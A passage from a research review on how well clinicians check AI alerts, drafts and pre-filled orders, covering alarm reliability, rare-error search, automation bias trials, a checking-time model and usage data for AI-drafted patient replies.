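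The second experiment let a new group check each alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. These participants checked most alarms even when 90% were false, and nobody in the groups with the least reliable alarms ignored nearly all of them. Because of the checking, participants in groups where 50% or fewer of the alarms were correct completed about 60 supply orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference in the third experiment. But when Manzey and colleagues added another task in the fourth, participants in the group with 10% correct alarms again ignored most of them.

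People ignored alarms when they couldn't check them or had too much else to do, but a low positive predictive value alone did not have this effect. The participants were students in short sessions, while clinicians face higher stakes and have far more practice. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that false alarms alone explain high override rates.

The green lights are a closer match for AI summaries and drafts, because nothing about a green light prompts anyone to check it. When 7% of green lights were wrong, participants in the second experiment checked about 40% of them without the additional task and about 9% with it.

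### Why searchers miss rare targets

If 99 of every 100 outputs are right, a person who checks them is looking for rare errors. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

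Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade press summary, describes a study of mammogram specialists by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. The specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. Other differences between the clinic and the test, such as interruptions, may explain part of the gap.

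*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers could distinguish targets from other items about equally well whether targets were rare or common. But they wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. According to a leading theory, people also give up sooner on each search when they expect to find nothing.

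Other researchers put more weight on haste or mind wandering. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people respond faster when targets are rare, and they can catch many of the resulting misses if they are allowed to correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they concluded that lapses of attention were the main reason people missed rare targets.

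The effect may be weaker at work than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told searchers after every trial whether they had been right. Clinicians who approve a drafted message rarely get such immediate feedback. The effect disappeared without feedback in two studies the review discusses, one on spotting road hazards and one on identifying cancerous blood cells. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a possible sign that journals were less likely to publish weak results. All of this research concerns visual search, whereas a person checking a summary has to compare its text with a chart.

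When errors become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. At Wolfe's miss rates, 1,000 images would produce 35 misses if half contained targets (7% of 500) and three if 1% did (30% of 10). Targets become 50 times rarer, but misses fall only about twelvefold. More accurate AI should likewise leave fewer undetected errors, although their number will fall by less than the error rate does.

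Particular kinds of error are also much rarer than errors as a whole. In a baggage-screening game that Mitroff and Biggs studied, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If this carries over to text, a reader who is good at noticing everyday clumsy phrases could still miss a wrong dose that appears once a year.

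### Monitoring alone and monitoring alongside other work

Adding another task changed how carefully people checked in the experiments on alarms, and earlier research on automated cockpits found a stronger effect. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at catching these if the software's reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

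*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this kind with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the software always corrected 14 of them, leaving two to catch, and for others it always corrected nine, leaving seven. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels. Participants with alternating reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the software's failures, while those with constant reliability continued to catch far fewer.

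To the researchers' surprise, when reliability was constant, participants whose software missed seven of sixteen malfunctions were no more vigilant than those whose software missed two. This is evidence that attention does not simply follow reliability, at least between 56% and 88%. Most embedded AI features would be useless with accuracy in that range, so the result may not apply to them.

Participants also neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The experimenters told them to focus on steering and fuel because the software would handle the gauges, but also warned them that it would miss some malfunctions. Clinicians get a similar mixed message when a hospital introduces a feature to save time and then asks staff to check everything it produces.

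Poor detection does not necessarily mean that people were careless, because looking at the gauges takes time away from their other tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often a person in such a simulator should look at the automated task and compares the result with published data. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the model's optimum. However, they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

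These experiments varied the work that competed with monitoring but kept the number of gauges the same. They support the claim that people check less when they have more to do, but only indirectly support the claim that people check each output less when there are more outputs. The first claim is also unsettled for clinical work, since Ancker and colleagues found no link between how many visits a clinician had in a year and how often the clinician ignored alerts.

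### What a fixed amount of checking time implies

A limit on reviewers' time links the number of outputs more directly to the attention each one gets. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes that reviewers can give every item the time it needs only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the time they have. Otherwise, they have to skip some items or examine each less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner may spend on each application. After such promotions, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

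Naito focuses on fields where anyone can submit work for review, and excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because a hospital controls its own caseload. But embedded features can multiply the outputs staff have to check for each patient, even if the number of patients stays the same.

To estimate how much this could matter, suppose a clinician has 3,000 seconds (50 minutes) a day to check AI outputs and divides the time equally among them. Suppose 1% of the outputs contain an error, and the chance of catching an error after t seconds of checking is 1 − exp(−t/20). This means that a clinician who has not yet found the error is equally likely to notice it in each further second. Finding an error takes 20 seconds on average, and a 20-second check finds 63% of errors.

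The curve and the 20 seconds are assumptions, not measurements of clinicians. The curve's form comes from the mathematical theory of search, which Koopman set out in the 1940s. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses it to model how people check AI drafts. With N outputs a day, the expected number of errors that get through is 0.01 × N × exp(−150/N).

| Outputs per day | Seconds for each | Errors per day | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through per day |
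|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0.6 | 8% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.0 | 22% | 0.22 |
| 150 | 20 | 1.5 | 37% | 0.55 |
| 300 | 10 | 3.0 | 61% | 1.82 |
| 600 | 5 | 6.0 | 78% | 4.67 |

With 60 outputs a day, one error gets through about every 20 days, but with 300, nearly two get through every day. A fivefold increase in outputs produces a 37-fold increase in undetected errors, because there are five times as many errors and the clinician is about 7.4 times as likely to miss each one.

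The number of errors the clinician catches also rises, from 0.55 to 1.18 a day. A hospital that relied on staff to report errors could see reports double and conclude that review had improved, even though the share of errors caught had fallen from 92% to 39%. Naito points out more generally that an institution can respond only to the errors it observes.

More accurate AI could cancel the effect, but the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03%, or one error in roughly 3,700 outputs. The clinician would then encounter an error about once every 12 working days. This calculation assumes that people would look just as carefully for such rare errors, but the low-prevalence effect gives some reason to doubt that.

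More time for checking would also reduce undetected errors. To hold them at 0.05 a day with 300 outputs, the clinician would need 82 seconds for each output, or almost seven hours a day in total. Some of this time could come from what the features save. By Memorial Hermann's figure, each drafted message saved nine seconds. If all 300 outputs saved that much and the clinician used the time for checking, each would get 19 seconds instead of 10, and about 1.2 errors a day would go undetected instead of 1.8. Features that save several minutes of writing could free time for much more checking, provided that the clinician didn't use it to see another patient.

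The 37-fold figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors take 20 seconds to find on average. At 10 seconds the increase is 273-fold, and at a minute it is about tenfold. These multiples can mislead because the largest ones start from close to zero. The number of errors that get through with 300 outputs varies much less, from 1.1 a day at 10 seconds to 2.5 at a minute.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve relating checking time to errors found. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checking catches obvious errors, while deeper checking takes more work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. If half of the errors take 5 seconds to find on average and half take 100, undetected errors rise from 0.18 to 1.56 a day, a little under ninefold. The clinician was already missing many of the difficult errors with 60 outputs, so having less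 time for each output made less difference.

If the total time and the error rate are fixed and the clinician divides the time equally, a fivefold increase in outputs will produce at least a fivefold increase in undetected errors. The increase will be larger if 50 seconds of checking catches a larger share of errors than 10 seconds does. Researchers could measure how much larger by planting known errors in outputs and timing how long readers take to find them.

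### Whether skimming is a sensible response

Most clinicians would say that a drug dose deserves a longer review than a billing suggestion. Economists call it rational inattention when people deliberately ignore information that isn't worth the effort of processing. On this view, average attention per output is a poor measure of oversight, because a good reviewer will neglect most outputs and study the few that matter.

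The same model supports the objection. Suppose that only 60 of the 300 outputs matter. If the clinician spends 10 seconds on every output, about 0.36 important errors and 1.46 minor errors get through each day. If the clinician spends all of the time on the 60 important outputs and leaves the rest unread, important errors fall to 0.05 a day, the same as with only 60 outputs in total, and about 2.4 minor errors get through. More errors get through overall than with equal reading, but this is a good trade if the minor errors stay minor.

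Lijo derives a rule that a worker should check an output only if the error rate exceeds the average time needed to find an error divided by the extra time lost if it is missed. With a 1% error rate and 20 seconds to find an error, checking is worthwhile only if a missed error takes up more than about 33 minutes of somebody's time beyond what fixing it at once would have taken. A clumsy sentence in a message almost never takes up that much time, but a missed allergy easily could.

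In Lijo's model, the best checking time for each output depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much worse it is to miss an error than to catch it at once, but not on the number of outputs. This is the main alternative to the premise that attention falls as outputs multiply. Clinicians would check each of 300 outputs as carefully as each of 60, unless the worthwhile checks no longer fit into the day. Ten seconds per output would be right if missing an error, rather than catching it at once, were as bad as losing about 55 minutes, and 50 seconds would be right if it were as bad as losing almost seven hours. Whether a busy clinician's skimming is reasonable or harmful therefore depends on how bad missed errors are, which few hospitals are likely to have estimated.

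The person who skims an output may not be the one who loses time when an error is missed. The rule includes all the time lost to an error, including that of the pharmacist who has to phone the ward and the patient who has to come back. A clinician who considers only the length of their own working day will check less than the rule recommends, even though that choice is sensible for them personally.

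Selective reading also requires users to tell which outputs matter before they read them. This is often easy when the outputs are of different types, since a dosing suggestion clearly deserves more care than a copay estimate. It is much harder within one type, such as chart summaries, because an omission doesn't show in the text.

Imperfect sorting can still be better than none. If the clinician correctly picks out 48 of the 60 important outputs and spends the remaining time on 12 minor ones, about 0.16 important errors get through each day. That is three times as many as with perfect sorting, but less than half as many as with equal reading. In this model, sorting beats equal reading as long as the clinician identifies more than about 43% of the important outputs. Picking at random would identify 20%. The objection is therefore harder to dismiss, because it requires only moderately good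 judgment from users.

Users also need a realistic idea of how often each feature is wrong. In one of Lijo's examples, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below that level, a person would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Few users will do this for each feature, and those who stop checking also stop learning about the feature's accuracy.

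A reviewer who is misinformed about a drafter's accuracy can respond sensibly to that information and still let many errors through. Lijo tested this by having AI models review briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment isn't evidence about people, who are not told how much harm an error would do and may not act on that information even if they are.

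Research on human searchers partly supports the idea that attention increases with the stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others. But when a target's reward and frequency conflicted, frequency influenced the search more. This is a problem for selective reading if the most serious errors are also among the rarest.

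Manzey and colleagues found that people were more cautious than the scoring justified. Participants lost the same number of points for missing a faulty container as for reworking a good one, yet they checked alarms that were probably false much more often than alarms that were probably true. They seemed to dislike missing a real problem more than acting on a false alarm. Clinicians also appear to respond to severity when an alert makes it clear. In the review by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors at one hospital overrode serious overdose warnings far less often than low-level interaction warnings.

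## Ignored alerts and accepted drafts as opposite failures

The quickest way for a doctor to deal with an overdose warning is to close it and carry on with the order they had already chosen. Generative AI more often writes the order, reply or clinical note for somebody to approve, and the quickest response is usually to accept it. Twenty years of data on ignored alerts therefore can't show, on their own, what happens when people stop reading drafts closely.

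### Four forms of output

AI outputs take four main forms, which differ in what happens when the user finishes the task as fast as possible without considering them. The user can dismiss an interruptive alert with one click, without following its advice. A passive flag doesn't need a click, so a user who is looking elsewhere never sees it. A draft awaiting signature goes out as the software wrote it, because signing or sending it completes the task. An action taken by default stands unless somebody reverses it, as when athenahealth's filter removes a fax from the staff queue.

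| Form of output | Result of inattention | If the output was right | If the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive alert | The advice disappears | A preventable error goes ahead | Little or no harm |
| Passive flag | Nobody sees it | A preventable error goes ahead | No harm |
| Draft awaiting signature | The user accepts it | The user saves time | A wrong order, note or message goes out |
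| Action taken by default | It stands | The user saves time | The error lasts until somebody finds it |

An inattentive user ignores alerts and accepts drafts. An ignored alert has no effect, whether it is correct or false. The user gets the full benefit of a correct draft, but accepting a wrong one can introduce an error that nobody would have made without the feature.

The design of the screen can make one form of output work more like another. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes message systems in which clinicians can start from the AI's draft or write a reply from scratch. A draft that nobody picks up is wasted, like an unseen flag. It becomes a draft awaiting approval only once the clinician decides to use it.

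Other designs make acceptance easier than refusal. *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing* describes pre-filled orders for genetic counselling in Epic's record system. Clinicians can sign them from their inbox without opening each patient's visit, but must give a reason to decline.

### One dosing error, as an alert and as a pre-filled order

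Patients take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. Suppose a doctor is admitting a patient who takes 15 mg a week, and the doctor picks "daily" from the menu by mistake. The software shows an alert that the usual schedule is weekly. The doctor has closed a dozen irrelevant alerts that morning and closes this one too, so the daily order goes to the pharmacy.

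Now suppose the hospital has an AI feature that reads referral letters and fills in the orders. It misreads this patient's letter and enters 15 mg daily. The doctor has signed a dozen correct orders that morning and signs this one too after the same two-second glance, so the pharmacy again receives the dangerous order.

A more careful doctor would have believed the alert but doubted the pre-filled order. If the hospital told its staff to trust the software more, they might heed more alerts but would also approve more bad orders. Telling them to trust it less would have the opposite effect.

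The hospital would also record the two lapses differently. It would count the dismissed alert as an override, which hospitals tend to see as a problem, and the signed order as an acceptance, which vendors tend to report as a success. Yet the ignored alert left the patient no worse off than in a hospital without alerts. The pre-filled order may have caused the error, since a doctor copying the dose from the letter would probably have entered it correctly.

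Many hospitals will have both alerts and pre-filled orders. The wrong pre-filled order would then trigger the alert, but this protects against the error only if the doctor still reads alerts. A doctor who clicked through both screens would accept the bad draft and ignore the alert on the same prescription.

Pre-filled orders led to mistakes long before generative AI. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, a study of how hospital pharmacists and doctors communicate, describes wrong prescriptions that doctors made by inadvertently accepting a default order. One doctor estimated that 30% to 40% of the pharmacists' review notes concerned doses that differed from the system's standard dose. Staff found these errors a particular problem on admissions wards, where doctors have to record what each patient already takes. Pharmacists had caught these errors,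 so the interviews don't show how many others reached patients.

*Electronic Health Record Transitions* describes a hospital that accidentally set the default dosing frequency of an important opioid too high. Clinicians should know the right dose of a drug, but according to the article they typically assume the suggested dose suits the patient.

### How strongly defaults steer clinicians

Hospitals have often changed default settings on purpose, and the results give some idea of how often clinicians accept what the software fills in. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviews nine such changes, all of which moved ordering in the intended direction. One was meant to get more doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. Doctors ordered the test for 7% of patients before the change, 59.4% while it was selected by default, and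 7.5% after the researchers removed the default. If doctors had come to think the test worthwhile, they would have kept ordering it, so the default itself probably caused most of the increase.

Defaults have less influence on some other decisions. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a randomised trial at 36 primary care and emergency sites, with 21,331 prescriptions. Lowering the default to 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by only 7.6 percentage points. Doctors may have firmer views on how many painkillers a patient needs than on whether to order a platelet count. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* reports that the average opioid prescription after surgery was 35% smaller over the five years following a similar change. However,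 opioid prescribing also fell across Connecticut in those years, so the default may not explain the whole reduction.

Accepting a default can also be good for patients. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested default orders in a trial with 562 patients whom an algorithm had identified as having advanced cancer. In one group, the software ordered a palliative care consultation, which the clinician could cancel by giving a reason. In this group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care, and fewer received cancer drugs near the end of life (6% against 16%). The trial didn't compare the default order with an alert that made the same recommendation, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the form of the output. The default also didn't guarantee a consultation, since more than half of the patients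 with a default order had none.

### Automation bias, alert fatigue and warranted trust

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked. Users make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. Both errors come from relying too much on the software's output, whereas people with alert fatigue respond to it too little.

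Alert fatigue appears as a decline over time in how often people respond to alerts. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers need to know how people would have performed without the AI's output, because people also make many mistakes unaided.

Accepting an output unchecked can also be a good decision. Trust is warranted if relying on the system gives better results on average than working without it or checking everything, given the time that checking takes. A user whose trust is warranted will still accept some wrong outputs, so a single accepted error doesn't prove that the user was careless.

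Lyell and colleagues had 120 Australian medical students in their final two years prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each case included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told students to check them against a drug reference they could open with one click.

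| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed far more dangers when the software overlooked them than when it offered no help. This is clear evidence of automation bias, because the students had the same patient information and drug reference in both situations.

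But relying on the alerts could still have been sensible. Students made about 0.57 errors per case without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with incorrect ones, counting both kinds of error equally. With a system that failed in a share *p* of cases, they would average about 0.14 + 1.28*p* errors, which is below 0.57 as long as *p* is less than about a third. The system in the experiment failed in half of cases, but most students could not have known that in advance, and a real system that bad would be unlikely to stay in use. The calculation assumes that students would behave the same way with a more reliable system, and it leaves out differences in how much harm each error does.

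These students followed about 92% of correct alerts and nearly two-thirds of false ones, while clinicians in many hospitals override about nine in ten alerts. Alerts can therefore produce automation bias as well as fatigue. The students saw at most one deliberately placed alert per case, had been told to expect high accuracy, and had little prescribing experience. Doctors who have spent years closing irrelevant warnings have learned to trust alerts less.

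Features that help people accept good advice can also make them worse at resisting bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the answer came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians adopted correct recommendations 77% of the time instead of 34%, but they resisted incorrect ones only 35% of the time instead of 92%. The physicians judged whether each citation was supportive, so those already inclined to agree with an answer may have been more likely to judge its citation supportive. Still, the overall gain suggests that their trust in the model was mostly warranted.

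### Experiments with faulty drafts and wrong advice

The experiment that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 comes closest to the daily use of an embedded feature. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient questions. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

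PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

At least 13 physicians missed each error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. They may have adjusted the tone or added a sentence. A hospital therefore can't assume that someone has checked an edited draft for accuracy, and counting only unedited drafts would understate how often errors got through.

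The study was small, so if 13 of 20 physicians missed an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. No separate group answered the same messages without drafts, so it is unclear how many physicians would have recognised the ketoacidosis from the parent's message alone. Because 22% of the drafts contained errors, participants had more chances to become suspicious than they would with a more accurate system. But a physician who knows the patient may catch errors that a participant in a simulation would not.

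*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The trial tested advice that physicians could choose to consult.

The 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, with suggestions from ChatGPT-4o available alongside their usual resources. Half received unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

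Physicians given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed suggestions for three of six patients. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three patients with unaltered suggestions, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The effect was probably larger still among physicians who read the flawed advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

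The gap may reflect both good advice raising scores and bad advice lowering them. The trial can't separate these effects because no group worked without AI, and other evidence on how much good advice helps is conflicting. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) discusses a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If good advice helped as little in Pakistan, the errors caused most of the gap. But if it helped as much as it did the 46 physicians whose accuracy rose by nearly 12 points, most of the gap could be help that the other group didn't get. The Pakistan trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled by wrong advice, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect.

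Researchers found a similar weakness among radiologists before hospitals began adopting language models widely. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The most experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

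Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The radiologists also never rated the images without the AI's suggestions, so some of their accuracy when the AI was right may have come from copying it. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice, but its percentages don't apply to ordinary screening.

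In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Like the students whose software failed to flag a dangerous medicine, these readers did worse with a faulty system than with none. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. People may therefore treat an AI's draft much as they would a competent colleague's.

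Errors in drafts are especially easy to accept for two reasons. First, correcting a draft takes more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Second, people usually see a draft before they have worked out their own answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI more often if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

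Users may not notice that they are checking less well. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* discusses a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In Biro's experiment, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful and 75% considered them safe to use. A hospital that relies on staff feedback will hear about alert fatigue, because staff complain about useless alerts, but it may hear only praise for drafts whose errors staff are missing.

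### How often clinicians use drafted replies

Clinicians in working hospitals turn down most AI-drafted replies to patients, so they don't seem to have a general habit of accepting whatever an AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to review.

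The 19.4% probably covers only the messages that staff answered. If it covered every message, staff would have used a draft for nearly all of their replies (19.4 out of every 20), which nobody would call low. On the more likely reading, they used only about 4% of all the drafts the system produced, so most drafts went unused, like ignored alerts.

Early results elsewhere were similar. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found average use of 20% in a pilot at Stanford. Hu and colleagues list two other live systems with rates of 12% and 17.5%. In the second, use rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up that included nurses, but staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a higher rate at a hospital working in a language other than English, where clinicians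 started from the draft in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of the text generally kept about 86% of it.

Clinicians also seem to spend time reading the drafts. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. This would be surprising if most physicians were sending drafts unread.

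Rejecting a draft and checking its facts are different skills. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. AI drafts were often too long, missed relevant follow-up questions or included irrelevant details. For instance, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she still had nausea. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

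Low use in New York and poor detection in Biro's experiment are compatible, since clinicians may reject most drafts for their style or relevance and still miss errors in the ones they keep. Physicians can discard a rambling draft at a glance because it isn't what they would have written, but a short, fluent reply with one outdated fact will look like something they would have written. To find out whether staff are missing such errors, a hospital would have to check the drafts they sent, because usage rates don't measure accuracy.

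Low use may also be a temporary result of poor drafts. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% after staff refined the AI's instructions. The logs end in August 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. As drafts improve, clinicians will have fewer reasons to discard them. Acceptance has reached 92% at Summit Health for insurance requests, a more routine task than answering patients.

### Where checking works

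Some experts catch most of an AI's errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those, or one in ten, the error made the pathologist's diagnosis worse. Diagnoses improved more often than they got worse. The result is more relevant to practice than the mammography experiment in one respect, because the errors came from a working system and were rare.

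Human review also improves notes written by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. The unedited notes had so many errors that reviewers had good reason to read closely. Even so, the paper warns that omissions are still hard to spot.

Relying on AI can bring large benefits even if people miss some of its mistakes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Their reading workload also fell by 44%. A radiologist in that programme has good reason to trust the AI, and lower scrutiny of each image would not by itself be evidence of worse care.

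### What happens when other features compete for attention

None of these studies varied the number of other AI features in use. The experiments gave participants one source of AI output at a time, and the usage studies of drafted replies didn't compare clinicians who had many other features with those who had few. The studies show that people sometimes accept wrong outputs, but not whether they accept more of them as the number of features grows.

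Lyell and colleagues came closest, by varying the difficulty of the work around a single alert system. In some cases students had to prescribe eight medicines instead of three, and in others they were interrupted with a dose calculation. Neither change made automation bias worse. However, the longer cases were hardly more difficult, since students without alerts missed the dangerous medicine in 48.3% of them and 45.8% of the short ones. After an interruption, the half-finished order was also still on the screen, where it could remind students where they had stopped.

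In the flight-simulator experiments, people missed more of the software's failures when they had other work to do, which gives some reason to expect an effect. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift as a further risk. But more features might also make people ignore drafts. Ignoring drafted replies would mostly waste the drafts, because clinicians would write their own, while ignoring the contents of pre-filled orders would let errors through.

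An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving clinicians the same messages and orders while randomly varying how many other AI features were active. The set would include some drafts with known errors and a few valid alerts. Another group would do the work without AI, to show how many errors people make unaided. If additional features use up attention, clinicians should dismiss more valid alerts and approve more faulty drafts. If the features make clinicians distrust the software, they should dismiss more valid alerts but approve fewer faulty drafts.

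## Whether scrutiny declines with repeated use

Staff could also check AI outputs less carefully over time, even if the number of outputs stays the same. A doctor who edits most AI-drafted messages in January may send most of them unedited by June.

Three processes could produce this change. With habituation, people check less because of repetition alone. This resembles the desensitization that researchers looked for in clinicians' responses to reminders. With justified trust, people check less because the system has proved reliable. With loss of skill, people still check but find fewer errors, for instance because the AI has taken over the work that kept them in practice.

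The doctor's hospital would need to know which process was occurring, because a reminder to read carefully might help a doctor who has habituated. The same reminder would waste the time of a doctor whose trust is justified, and would do little for one who no longer recognises the errors.

### What data would tell them apart

Logs of approvals and reading times are not enough to show that scrutiny has declined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several warning signs that such logs could contain, including review times that fall while approvals stay constant, and fewer disagreements with the AI. But people also review faster with practice, and they disagree less when the system improves.

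Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors in June than in January, their checking has become less effective, regardless of any change in the AI's accuracy. Further tests would be needed to find out why.

A hospital could test for habituation by telling reviewers the true error rate at the start and keeping it constant. Reviewers would learn nothing new about reliability from later outputs, so if they still caught fewer errors over the weeks, repetition would be the likely cause. Tiredness could have the same effect within a day, but it should pass after a night's sleep.

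Justified trust should respond to evidence. People who check a feature less because it has been reliable should check it more once they learn of several errors, and they should keep checking features with worse records. To decide whether their trust is justified, the hospital would also have to weigh the harm from missed errors against the time saved.

To test for loss of skill, the hospital could tell reviewers that a particular output contains an error and give them unlimited time to find it. Those who succeed still have the skill and had only stopped using it. The hospital could also test staff without the AI, but it would need results from before the AI arrived for comparison.

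### Reviewers of AI-written code

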